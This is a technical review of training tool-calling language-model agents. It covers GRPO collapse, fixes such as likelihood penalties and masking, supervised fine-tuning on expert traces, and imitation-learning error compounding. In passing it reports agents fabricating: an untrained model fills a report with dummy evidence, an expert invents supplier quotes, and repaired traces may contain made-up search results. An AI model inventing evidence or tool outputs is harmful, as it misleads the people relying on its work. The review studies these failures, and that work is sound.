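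Hao and colleagues compared GRPO alone with several ways of adding correct examples. Some category scores in their main table contradict the gains and averages printed beside them, so only the averages appear here. The averages include a fourth category, long conversations, that was absent from training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| SFT on BFCL | 16.75 | 20 |
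| GRPO | 0 | 1.5 |
| SFT on BFCL, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| SFT on another tool dataset, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| GRPO with a correct trace in each group | 1.5 | 0 |
| GRPO with hints | 0 | 0.75 |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed questions | 20 | 23.25 |
| The same, plus written reflections | 25.75 | 19.5 |

Running SFT before GRPO prevented a final collapse in the Qwen2.5 model but not in the Qwen3 model. Nearly all of the Qwen2.5 model's improvement came from SFT, and GRPO added half a point. In the Qwen3 model, GRPO undid what the model had learned from SFT.

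These scores come from the last checkpoint of each run. Partway through training, after SFT and some GRPO, the Qwen3 model did much better than with GRPO alone. Saving a checkpoint before the collapse would have kept some of that gain, but further training could still have led to collapse.

Hao and colleagues blame a mismatch in format for the Qwen3 collapse. Qwen3 normally writes its reasoning between special markers before it acts. To switch this off during reinforcement learning, they put an empty pair of thinking markers before each action. The SFT examples went straight to the call without markers, so the model had practised calls in one context and then had to produce them in another. They report that runs with and without the markers support this explanation. If they're right, the problem was mainly how closely the examples matched the later training, rather than imitation itself.

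### Correct examples during reinforcement learning

An alternative to running SFT first is to add correct examples during GRPO. Hao and colleagues replaced one of the eight attempts in each group with a correct trace. In another run, the model made two of the eight attempts with a hint in its prompt. Both methods failed on BFCL for both models.

One likely reason is that GRPO is designed to learn from text the model has just written under the same conditions. A correct trace from elsewhere can be very improbable under the model's current policy. Hints create a similar problem, because the update is computed as if the model had written the resulting attempt without the hint. In the Qwen2.5 runs, both methods moved the model much further from its starting point than ordinary GRPO did.

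Alternating between SFT and GRPO worked better. After a round of GRPO, Hao and colleagues collected the questions on which every attempt had failed and trained the model by SFT on the correct calls. They then returned to GRPO, making the rounds longer as training went on. Each SFT stage gave the model more practice at well-formed calls before the next GRPO round could distort them.

The best result for Qwen2.5 came from also training the model on reflections, in which GPT-5-mini described the mistakes in the model's attempts and wrote out better sequences of calls. With Qwen3, adding reflections lowered the score from 23.25 to 19.5, slightly below SFT alone. Alternation without reflections was more consistent, beating SFT alone by 3.25 points with both models.

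The comparison is flawed because the two methods trained on correct traces at different learning rates (the size of each training step). The SFT stages used a rate of 0.00001, ten times the GRPO rate, while correct traces mixed into GRPO groups shared the GRPO rate. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that this shared rate may explain some of the instability. Their results favour alternation as they ran it, but don't establish that mixing correct traces into a group must fail.

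### The cost in other formats

A model that learns to write calls in one format may lose the ability to write them in another. Hao and colleagues tested this with ACEBench, a second benchmark, whose tools and situations did not appear in training. They ran it once with Qwen's own call format, which the training had used, and once with ACEBench's format. These are the average scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

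| Training | New tools, familiar format | New tools, new format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 26 |
| SFT on BFCL | 24.1 | 0 |
| GRPO | 0 | 24.75 |
| SFT on BFCL, then GRPO | 6.5 | 0 |
| GRPO with a correct trace in each group | 23.2 | 25.75 |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed questions | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| The same, plus written reflections | 25.8 | 12 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the model's score in the new format from 26 to 0. Its score in the familiar format fell much less, so the model could still choose tools and arguments but had come to depend on one format for writing them.

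After GRPO, by contrast, the model that wrote only empty calls in the familiar format scored 24.75 in the new one, almost as much as before training. This is the best evidence for the claim that in a collapse, a few control tokens keep the model from using its skill, but the skill isn't erased. The evidence comes mostly from single-step tasks, though. On the multi-turn part of ACEBench in the new format, the model scored 0 both before and after training, so the test can't show whether any skill at longer tasks survived.

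The model trained with SFT and then GRPO seemed to have escaped collapse on BFCL, but with new tools in the same format it scored 6.5, far below the model trained with SFT alone. A model's score on the training benchmark can therefore stay stable even when its performance elsewhere has been damaged.

No version in the table beats the untrained model in either column. That may be unsurprising with 300 training questions, and Hao and colleagues list the small dataset as a limitation. A developer who wants an agent to work in several harnesses would have reason to include several call formats in the SFT examples, though this study didn't try it.

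### When correct calls become less likely

In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of collapse in the training updates. They used the *Search-R1* recipe to train search agents from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. With ordinary GRPO, all four runs collapsed within 300 steps.

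A GRPO update should make successful attempts more likely. Deng and colleagues checked this by measuring the change in the log-probability of each action $y_t$ in such an attempt:

$$\Delta_t = \log p_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid \text{context}) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid \text{context})$$

If the sum of these changes over the attempt is close to zero or negative, they call it "lazy likelihood displacement".

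The supplier task shows how training can make a correct call less likely. Suppose four attempts all begin with the same correct list call, and two of them then misread the quotes. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, which cancel out on the shared call, so the update barely changes its probability. Now suppose one of the successful attempts used three single calls instead. The list call then appears in one success and two failures, so training makes it less likely even though it was correct.

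By around step 140 of the search runs, about 60% of wrong attempts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct attempt.

The effect can reinforce itself. For a given advantage, the update to a token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. Failed attempts with low probability under the model therefore produce larger updates than likely ones. As training lowers the probability of the text the model writes, the updates grow and lower it further.

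In one run, the probability of correct attempts stayed flat at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward rose throughout. The probability then dropped sharply, the updates became enormous and the reward collapsed. The share of valid searches and the length of the responses had barely changed until then, so counting malformed calls would have given no early warning. In the runs by Hao and colleagues, however, stray markers appeared before the collapse.

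To test their explanation, Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies to attempts with an advantage of zero or more:

$$L \propto \sum_{\text{actions}} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_k \delta_k > 0\right] \sum_k \max(0, \delta_k)$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the amount by which the log-probability of token $k$ has fallen. The first factor is 1 if the action as a whole has become less likely and 0 otherwise, so the penalty is zero for actions that have become more likely.

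A penalty weight of 0.2 prevented collapse in all four models. For the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, a weight of 0.01 only delayed collapse from about step 200 to step 220. Average accuracy rose from 33.6% to 44.1% for that model and from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7-billion-parameter base model. The lower figure for each model comes from its best checkpoint before collapse, so the improvement isn't only from avoiding a broken final model.

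The smaller base model had a milder form of the missing-call problem, because it tended to search only once. The ordinary penalty raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 36.0%. Accuracy reached 44.0% when Deng and colleagues protected the final answer less than the reasoning and searches before it.

### Failed attempts that keep pushing

*ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on household tasks in a text game, online shopping, the puzzle Sokoban and mathematics with tools. Most runs used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. For every task except mathematics, the model first went through SFT on successful traces from Qwen3 models. This stage raised GRPO's success rate on the household game by 20.7 points.

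Even after SFT, training with two newer methods, CISPO and SAPO, improved quickly on the household game and then collapsed around step 130. The share of correctly formatted actions dropped sharply at the same time, despite a penalty for bad format. Both methods clip more tolerantly than standard clipping, which stops pushing a token down once $w$, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, falls below a set limit. With CISPO and SAPO, tokens in a failed attempt can still be pushed down after the model has already made them much less likely.

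Wang and colleagues found that failed attempts with a low $w$ accounted for a rapidly growing part of the change in the model as training collapsed. They tried three remedies, including a mask that simply removed such attempts from the update. The table gives success rates on the household game:

| Method | Unchanged | Stronger KL penalty | Larger update batches | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISPO | 54.4% | 38.5% | 21.6% | 78.9% |
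| SAPO | 25.2% | 48.1% | 64.3% | 76.9% |

For comparison, ordinary GRPO reached 62.4%, and GSPO, which clips whole responses, reached 78.6%. Masking these failed attempts worked much better than restraining the model in general, which is good evidence that the attempts caused the damage.

### Observations unlike anything in training

Tools add text to the context that the model would never have written itself. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how this can destabilise training before the usual measurements show a problem.

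The variance of the updates grows with the square of the ratio between an action's new probability and its probability under the reference model. Raising a probability by 0.01 multiplies it by 1.05 if it starts at 0.2, but by 11 if it starts at 0.001. A few improbable actions can therefore dominate a batch, and more of the model's actions are improbable after an unfamiliar tool result.

In a small, short experiment with an open model, Microsoft measured the most extreme ratios separately for contexts with and without tool output. These ratios grew steadily after tool output but stayed stable or shrank elsewhere. The average loss, reward and entropy looked normal throughout. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth. Microsoft presents the experiment as a diagnosis and doesn't claim how much of agents' instability this growth explains.

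Deng and colleagues also found that models give their own responses lower probability as the number of tool results in the context rises. But the probability of the agent's first search fell faster than that of its second action, and dropped below it around step 110, even though the agent writes the first search before seeing any tool results. This suggests that unfamiliar tool results weren't the main cause in their runs. Cancellation between correct and incorrect attempts explains the pattern better, because the first search is what those attempts most often have in common.

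The empty calls in the study by Hao and colleagues can also occur without unfamiliar observations. In the familiar format, the collapsed model scored 0 even on tasks that needed only one function.

### How the explanations compare

These explanations overlap more than they conflict. The penalty used by Deng and colleagues protects successful attempts, while the mask in *ARLArena* removes some of the harmful failed ones. Nobody has run both on the same model and task, so it isn't clear whether they address one problem or two. Wang and colleagues compared their mask with other remedies in the same setting, but only for two methods with tolerant clipping. Hao and colleagues compared many ways of adding correct examples but didn't test what causes the control tokens to increase.

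Deng and colleagues argue against two other explanations for GRPO's collapse: that it comes from differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them, or that low-probability failed responses are enough to cause it. They point out that neither explains why the older method, PPO, stays stable where GRPO collapses. This argument is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, and PPO isn't always stable, since one PPO run in the first *RAGEN* study collapsed on a grid puzzle.

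Results also conflict for GSPO, which clips by whole responses. It was stable in *ARLArena*, but Deng and colleagues report that it collapsed on search tasks, and that their penalty raised its accuracy from 33.1% to 45.1%. The *ARLArena* model had gone through SFT on its task and the search model hadn't. That might explain the difference, but so might the tasks or the models themselves.

Nearly all these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Of the failures they found, the format collapse in the two smallest models is the least likely to occur in larger ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 3.5% of its tasks before training, so GRPO had very few successes to reinforce, and larger models usually start with more reliable tool calls. Developers have also trained much larger agents on attempts with thousands of tool calls, which would hardly be possible if collapse were inevitable.

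However, size alone doesn't guarantee stable training, since the 7-billion-parameter search models collapsed just as the 3-billion-parameter ones did. The cancellation on shared calls follows from how GRPO computes advantages, whatever the size of the model. It may become more common as agents improve, because more of their failed attempts will begin correctly. None of these studies tested whether the cancellation does serious damage in a much larger model.

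## What training on expert traces changes

In the experiments on collapse, a short SFT stage on successful traces kept some agents calling their tools during reinforcement learning. SFT also changes how many calls a model makes, which tools it picks and what it does after an error, and not all of these are improvements.

### From an expert's attempts to training examples

In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to improve small machine-learning programs. An agent starts with a working program, such as an image classifier, and has 50 steps or an hour to raise its score by more than 10%. It can edit and run code, and it can call diagnostic tools from a library of 67, which report things like missing values in a table, the range of pixel values in a set of images, or whether a training curve has flattened. Most of the programs have a planted fault, such as pixel values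 on the wrong scale. A quarter of the 80 training tasks have none, so an agent can't learn to apply a standard repair without checking for a fault first.

The procedure starts with a stronger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, making 100 attempts at each task, 8,000 in all. For each task, Gemini worked from a plan of investigation written by another language model that had read the reference solution. The plan for an image classifier lists checks of the pixel range, the cropped images and the accuracy on rare classes. It includes a repair for each possible finding and advice to leave the preprocessing alone if the checks find nothing. It doesn't include the corrected code, so Gemini still had to call the tools to find out which case applied.

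Gemini did better with the diagnostic tools only when it also had a plan. On 25 test tasks, it succeeded in 65.2% of runs without the tools, 61.2% with them, and 74.4% with both the tools and a plan. Claude Sonnet 5 also did slightly worse with the tools. Annotators read the failed runs and found that failures from unnecessary or repeated calls rose from 4.0% to 13.2% of all Claude runs when it had the tools, while failures from misreading or misusing a tool's output rose from 4.4% to 12.4% for Gemini. Traces from an expert without a plan would probably have contained some of these habits, because a run can succeed despite them.

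Yu and colleagues then filtered the traces, keeping one only if the program ran, the submission was valid, and the score beat the starting program's by more than one standard deviation, measured over ten runs of that program with different random seeds. The last condition removes most traces that improved only by luck, but if the scores follow a bell curve, the unchanged program run with a new seed would still pass about one time in six. They also grouped similar traces and kept the one with the largest improvement from each group, which favours lucky traces slightly more. This left 6,700 traces.

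Filtering traces by outcome doesn't check how the expert reached the answer. In the supplier task, an expert that invents its quotes still names Birch a third of the time, and those traces would all pass an answer check. This is one reason to read some traces by hand. Yu and colleagues audited 5% of theirs, partly to see whether the reasoning agreed with the observations.

The student's training examples contain the task, the tool descriptions, the expert's calls and the real observations, but not the plan, so the student has to learn to make the same checks without advice. This works if the plan only told the expert where to look, but does harm if a hint gave away the answer. For example, if an expert already knows that Birch is cheapest and names it without asking for quotes, a student that imitates the trace without seeing the hint learns to make up an answer. The hand audit also looked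 for traces that revealed the plan.

Finally, the student trains on the expert's tokens, with the observations masked. This stage takes only about 310 updates, from three passes over 6,700 traces in batches of 64.

It also matters that the traces record complete attempts with real tools. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, from a different group, reports that such traces gave a much stronger starting point than stitched ones, which were made by adding tool calls to existing reasoning.

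Yu and colleagues tested the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to separate the effects of the tools and the plan. SFT on Gemini's traces without diagnostic tools led to 39.2% success on the test tasks, compared with 41.2% for traces with the tools but no plan and 44.4% for traces with both. On ten further tasks from new data sources or with new targets, the figures were 32%, 35% and 41%. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but success rose with each addition on both sets of tasks. Adding the plan, which the student never saw, gave the larger gain.

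Putting the advice in the prompt takes fewer resources than training, and may be enough for a strong model. A general guide to the diagnostic tools raised Gemini's success rate from 61.2% to 68.4%. The best of three similar guides raised the untrained 35-billion-parameter model's rate only from 35.6% to 39.2%. The smaller model gained more from examples than from written instructions, but it had thousands of examples and only about a page of advice.

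### Repairing flawed traces

Filtering out bad traces tends to remove the hard tasks too, because those are the tasks the expert fails. In *Guided by Trajectories*, Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tried repairing the bad traces instead.

Their expert was a small model that had already learned, through reinforcement learning, to use a search engine and a Python interpreter. It made two attempts at each of 10,000 questions, with at most three tool calls per attempt. Of the 20,000 traces, 8,413 ended in the right answer. These received a quality score:

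$$S = 0.4\,S_{\text{conf}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{len}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{rep}}$$

The first term, $S_{\text{conf}}$, is 0 if the trace contains a word of doubt such as "maybe", "seems" or "recheck", and 1 otherwise. $S_{\text{len}}$ is highest for the shortest correct trace on the same question, and $S_{\text{rep}}$ falls as phrases repeat. A trace must score above 0.86 to count as good. A single word of doubt caps the score at 0.6, so the trace fails however well the expert used its tools.

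A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then received each flawed trace with its question. Its prompt told it to work out silently what had gone wrong and to write a new trace from scratch. The new trace counted as a repair only if it passed the same scoring:

| Original trace | Number | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good score | 5,938 | Not needed |
| Right answer, low score | 2,475 | 1,491 (60%) |
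| Wrong answer | 11,587 | 5,687 (49%) |

The final training set had 13,116 traces, more than half of them repaired. In one example, the original agent ran faulty code, then corrected it after the result looked wrong. The repaired version has the right code on the first try. This makes the trace tidier, but it removes an example of an agent recovering from a mistake from the student's training data.

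Gong and colleagues don't say whether a harness ran the repairer's calls in these traces, and the prompt asks for a complete trace with the results included. Without a harness, the repairer would have made those results up. Gong and colleagues also mention masking tool results only for the reinforcement learning stage, while their formula for the SFT loss covers the whole trace. If the repairer did make up the results and the SFT loss included them, the student was trained to write invented search results.

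The repairs had little measurable effect on the SFT stage. The model averaged 28.84 over four benchmarks after SFT with the repaired traces and 28.77 without them. With repairs, it scored 0.3 to 1.8 points higher on three benchmarks but solved one fewer problem on AIME 2024. That test has so few problems that the loss almost cancelled the other gains. The training set with repaired traces was also more than twice as large, so the gains may come from the extra data rather than the repairs.

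The flawed traces may be more useful when contrasted with repaired ones. Gong and colleagues trained a reward model on 7,178 pairs of flawed traces and their repaired versions, then added its score to the reward during reinforcement learning. The average benchmark score rose to 34.95, compared with 28.97 without the reward model. But five of those six points came from AIME 2024, where the model solved seven problems instead of one.

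### Giving reinforcement learning something to compare

A group of attempts teaches GRPO something only if the rewards differ. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a group with both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Groups with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
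| 5% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 100% | 33.7% |

Yu and colleagues used eight groups of eight attempts in each update. An update of that size would contain an average of 0.6 useful groups at a success rate of 1%, and 6.7 at 20%. The standard argument for a cold start is that if a few hundred SFT updates raise an agent's success rate from 1% to 20%, each update in the later, more compute-intensive training will contain nearly eleven times as many useful groups.

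But having more useful groups doesn't guarantee that the model learns from them. In Hao and colleagues' study, SFT on Qwen2.5-1.5B would have raised the share of useful groups from about 25% to 77% if all tasks were equally hard, yet GRPO then added only half a point.

The argument also explains little about the machine-learning agents. The smaller of them, Qwen3-8B, succeeded in 24.8% of runs before any training. At that rate about 90% of groups would already be mixed, again assuming tasks of equal difficulty. (Real tasks differ, so some groups would still have contained only failures.)

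But GRPO also needs variety in what the agent does. The untrained 35-billion-parameter model called a tool for inspecting data in only about 6% of its attempts. At that rate, only 39% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one data check, and the other groups would provide no evidence of whether checking helps. After SFT, the model checked data in 52% of its attempts, so nearly every group would contain attempts both with and without a check.

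Yu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with and without the SFT stage. "SPICE" is their own reward, described below. Each cell gives success on the 25 ordinary test tasks, then on the ten tasks with new sources or targets:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% / 20% | 35.6% / 31% |
| SFT | 38.4% / 32% | 44.4% / 41% |
| Outcome reward, no SFT | 29.6% / 24% | 41.2% / 36% |
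| SFT, then outcome reward | 39.2% / 33% | 48.0% / 44% |
| SPICE, no SFT | 43.6% / 31% | 58.8% / 43% |
| SFT, then SPICE | 52.4% / 36% | 69.2% / 48% |

With either reward, the agents ended up better if they had gone through SFT first. But on the ordinary tasks, reinforcement learning with the outcome reward added less after SFT: 0.8 and 3.6 points, compared with 4.8 and 5.6 points for the models that had skipped SFT. The agents trained on expert traces started reinforcement learning with an advantage, and most of it remained afterward. They also had more training in total, because only the reinforcement learning stage was the same for both groups.

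The outcome reward did not preserve everything that SFT had taught, as the behaviour of the 35-billion-parameter agent shows:

| Training | Attempts with a data check | Attempts with a verification check | Diagnostic calls per attempt | Different diagnostic tools per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52% | 78% | 7 | 4 |
| SFT, then outcome reward | 16% | 26% | 9 | 2 |
| SFT, then SPICE | 54% | 94% | 11 | 8 |

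After training with the outcome reward, the agent made more calls but used fewer kinds of tool, and it skipped most of the checks it had learned from the expert. Some of the extra calls may have been sensible, since an agent can use one tool on several files. But the results of the calls hardly affected whether the agent succeeded. Yu and colleagues blanked out the result of one diagnostic call and let the agent carry on. Success fell by 4.6 points for calls that SPICE scores highly and didn't fall for low-scoring ones.

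GRPO's uniform credit may explain this, because it can't easily connect a useful check with the repair several steps later. SPICE gives each call its own score instead. A frozen copy of the model computes the probability of the call twice, once with a short summary of a solution known to work ($q_{\text{with}}$) and once without it ($q_{\text{without}}$). For a call of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$d = \frac{\log q_{\text{with}} - \log q_{\text{without}}}{n}$$

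The score is positive if knowing the solution makes the call more likely. In the supplier task, a summary in which one request covered all three suppliers would make the list call more likely and a call to an unrelated tool less likely. Yu and colleagues average $d$ over up to eight summaries, scale it, and add it to the reward for success. They don't show the agent the summaries.

With SPICE, the agent kept the expert's checks and used their results. Blanking out the result of a high-scoring call lowered success by 26.1 points. However, the reward doesn't penalize surplus calls, and an agent can increase it by making more calls that fit the summaries, which may partly explain why the count rose to 11. The runs without SFT also drew on expert knowledge, because the first summaries came from successful expert traces.

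### Fewer calls in one study, many more in another

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, report one case where training on expert traces reduced wasted calls. Their agents had 1,780 scientific tools for solving 259 problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, made 16.55 calls per problem and solved 23.4% of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 made 3.41 calls per problem and solved 41.3%. Across all the models tested, the number of calls was only weakly related to success (a correlation of −0.18), so the count alone is a poor guide to how good an agent is.

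SFT on 11,074 traces, with no reinforcement learning, raised the 8-billion-parameter model to 30.1%. Shen and colleagues say that it also made fewer calls. They measure efficiency with a score that combines success with path length:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{L_i}{\max(P_i, L_i)}$$

$S_i$ is 1 if the agent solved problem $i$ and 0 otherwise, $L_i$ is the length of a reference solution, and $P_i$ is the length of the agent's own path. The score rose from 0.09 to 0.16, partly because the agent solved more problems. Dividing the score by the success rate removes this effect and gives the average efficiency on solved problems, which rose from about 0.38 to 0.53, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5. If efficiency had been uniform across solved problems both before and after, the paths would have shrunk from about 2.6 to 1.9 times the reference length.

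The gains came almost entirely on long problems. Success rose from 7.0% to 20.3% on problems needing at least eight steps, but only from 44.4% to 45.5% on those needing three or fewer. The model also improved from 18.4% to 23.3% without tools, so much of what it learned seems to have been science rather than tool use. The headline figures come from the best checkpoint, so they are somewhat inflated.

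In *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the number of calls changed in the opposite direction. The agents do office work, such as reading spreadsheets and reports to produce a finished document. The expert was Claude Opus 4.5, which solved about 4,000 tasks built around real files from the web. A language model checked each of the expert's documents against the task's requirements. If a document missed a reasonable requirement, the expert had one chance to revise it, so the filter repaired some traces as well as rejecting others.

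The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 3,000 of the expert's traces and then went through GRPO on 1,000 other tasks. Pan and colleagues tested all three versions on GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks:

| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with tool calls, per task | 6.7 | 39.0 | 33.1 |
| Tool-call errors, per task | 2.88 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
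| Errors per step | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Tasks completed | 86.8% | 78.2% | 90.9% |
| Score | 32.4 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Reopened the document after writing it | 0.5% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Errors followed by writing the document anyway | 55% | 16% | 11% |
| Documents with placeholder text | 12.5% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Numbers that also appear in the task or its files | 31.2% | 34.6% | 38.8% |

After SFT, the model made nearly six times as many errors but did much better work. The errors-per-step figures, calculated from the two rows above them, barely changed, so the model didn't become noticeably more reliable at any one step. Instead, it kept working after errors, whereas before training it tended to give up on a file after one or two and write the document anyway. The rate isn't quite the share of calls that failed, because a step can contain several calls. Later steps may also be harder than early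 ones, in which case a constant rate would hide some improvement.

In one task, the agent had to write a report on a materials test using measurements from a spreadsheet. The untrained model couldn't find the values, gave up and filled the report with dummy evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked harder but turned key measurements into blanks and drew empty charts. The fully trained student also hit errors when reading the file and drawing the plots, but fixed them, computed the hardness values and checked the finished charts.

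The rest of the table is consistent with this, but simple text-matching rules produced all of its measures, and some are crude. An error counts as "followed by writing the document anyway" only if the agent writes the document with at most one successful step in between, so the measure misses an agent that takes three successful steps without addressing the error and then writes the document. The measure of reopening a document doesn't show whether the agent found its mistakes.

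After SFT, the student reopened nearly every document it wrote, but the share of its numbers that also appear in the task or its files rose by only 3.4 points. That share is a weak test for fabrication, since a correctly computed total won't appear in those sources and an invented "12" very likely will. The small rise is still a little discouraging, because no other measure comes closer to tracing where the numbers came from. Imitation taught the student to look as though it was checking its work, and most of the time it probably was.

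The completion rate fell from 86.8% to 78.2% after SFT. Of the longer attempts, 8.2% reached the 100-step limit. If attempts without a document score zero, the average score of completed attempts rose from about 37 to 58, which more than offset the drop in completion. On the same assumption, that average was about 56 after GRPO, so most of the later improvement came from completing more attempts.

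The results of these two studies are compatible, because in both of them imitation moved the model towards what its expert did. The science model started with 16.55 calls per problem, many of them repeats, and trained on traces that were direct. The office model started with 6.7 steps per task and trained on expert traces that averaged 18.

### The expert's habits

The office student, however, took 39 steps, about twice as many as its expert, although the expert's figure comes from the training tasks and the student's from GDPval. A weaker model that has learned to keep trying, but fails as often as before, will need more steps to make progress. The student's longer attempts scored slightly lower than its shorter ones, so the extra length wasn't a sign of better work.

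The student learned the habit from few examples. It scored 43.3 on GDPval with 1,000 expert traces, 44.9 with 2,000, and 45.5 with 4,000, so the first thousand brought most of the gain. Additional traces helped more on tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, where the score on 100 held-out tasks kept rising, from 0.486 to 0.617 out of 1.

A student can also pick up unintended habits. The traces that Gong and colleagues trained on were short and free of doubt, and after reinforcement learning with their trace-level reward, the student's attempts averaged 251 tokens, close to the 236 of the model that wrote the original traces. A student trained on the same SFT traces but rewarded only for format and the answer averaged 531, so the brevity came at least partly from the trace-level reward, which was itself trained on the repaired traces. Shorter attempts save money, but an agent that never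 writes "recheck" may also check less. The benchmarks scored only final answers, so they wouldn't show whether the student had become overconfident about its tools.

Shen and colleagues, by contrast, kept mistakes in their traces. They built the traces by chaining tools whose inputs and outputs fit together and running the chains. When a call failed, they corrected its arguments, ran it again, and left both calls in the trace. They had good reason to, since across 6,617 errors in the models they tested, the typical model changed its next call only about a third of the time.

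The table shows what different traces did to the 8-billion-parameter model. None of the versions had any reinforcement learning in the study:

| Training traces | Success with tools |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| Scientific tools, with failed calls and corrections | 30.1% |
| Scientific tools, without failed calls | 26.6% |
| Physics tools only | 28.2% |
| Chemistry tools only | 28.2% |
| General tools, such as web search and calendars | 18.5% |

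Leaving out the failures reduced the gain by about half. This agrees with *AgentRobustBench*, where SFT on clean examples left a model almost unable to recover from a temporary fault. The evidence is not conclusive, because the version without failures did better on the materials problems (14.7% against 9.1%), though there were only 37 of these. But a developer who removes every mistake, as the repair prompt does, should at least test the agent on calls that fail.

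The last row shows that training on traces of tool calls can make a model worse than training on no traces when the tools are unrelated to the task. On one problem about the load that a steel frame can bear, the model trained on scientific traces made two calls, one for each direction of the force, and reported both results. The model trained on general tools made seven calls, including two drawings of the frame. It computed the same two loads but reported only one in its answer.

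Training on traces also did not remove redundant calls altogether. In a run that Shen and colleagues label as coming from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, the agent had to find the largest torque that a steel rod inside an aluminium tube could take. Its first six calls were valid and useful. It then repeated the last two, with the same arguments, for 44 more rounds, until the harness stopped it before it had given an answer.

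## Why fewer basic errors do not guarantee a finished task

An agent can make only valid calls and still fail, like the fine-tuned science agent that repeated two correct calls until the harness stopped it. Long tasks make failure more likely because every necessary step has to go right. Suppose the supplier agent must order 20 different parts, one step each, and gets each order right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent and it can't repair them, it gets all 20 orders right in 36% of attempts ($0.95^{20}$). At 99% per order, the figure is 82%.

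Repairs change these numbers a lot. The table assumes that a retry is as reliable as a first try:

| Right on the first try | No repairs | Notices half its errors and retries once | Notices every error and retries once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right and repairs its errors finishes tasks more often than one that gets 99% right but repairs none of its errors. This fits the office agents in *Agent-R²*, whose work improved much more after SFT than their per-step error rate, which hardly changed.

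An agent can repair only the errors it notices. A malformed tool call produces an error message, but an order for the wrong part produces an ordinary confirmation. Training on expert traces therefore mostly removes the basic errors that the agent had the best chance of repairing anyway.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands what "quantity" means will get all 20 orders wrong, while one that understands it may get all 20 right. This raises the rate of complete success above 36%, but it also makes retries less useful, because the agent will probably repeat its mistake.

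### How one mistake leads to others

An agent trained to imitate expert traces may become less reliable after its first mistake. The traces mostly show situations that a competent agent gets into, so a mistake can leave the imitating agent in a situation it has no example for. It is then more likely to make another mistake.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the student errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations that the expert visits, and in the worst case never recovers, so that every later step is bad too. A first error at step $t$ of a task with $T$ steps spoils $T-t+1$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

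$$\text{expected bad steps} \le \varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the task's length. With an error rate of 1%, a student that never recovers can expect about 2 bad steps in a 20-step task and 7 in a 40-step task. If it recovered at once each time, the figures would be only 0.2 and 0.4.

With Geoffrey Gordon, Ross and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The idea is to let the student make its mistakes during training and have the expert show what to do next. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the policy that acts in round $t$ as a mixture:

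$$\pi_t = \beta_t\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_t)\,\hat{\pi}_t$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat{\pi}_t$ is the current student, and $\beta_t$ is the expert's share. The expert labels each situation encountered with the action it would have taken. The student then trains on the labelled situations from all rounds so far. Ross and his colleagues used this method to steer a car in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros., and it beat earlier methods at both.

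In the supplier task, the student might send `get_quote("Alder, Birch, Cedar", "forty")` and receive the error, and the expert would then write the corrected call. A collection of the expert's own successful traces would rarely contain that example. The drawback of DAgger is that it needs an expert throughout training. Reinforcement learning doesn't provide an expert's labels, but it also puts the student in situations created by its own actions, which is one reason it can improve error recovery after imitation.

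Foster, Block and Misra replied in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that imitation from fixed traces can avoid the quadratic growth. ("Behavior cloning" is the older name for this kind of imitation.) They assume training uses the log-probability loss, as SFT does, and the total reward for an attempt stays within a fixed range however long the task is, as an outcome reward of 0 or 1 does. They also assume the student can represent the expert's policy, and the set of policies it chooses from isn't too complex for the amount of data.

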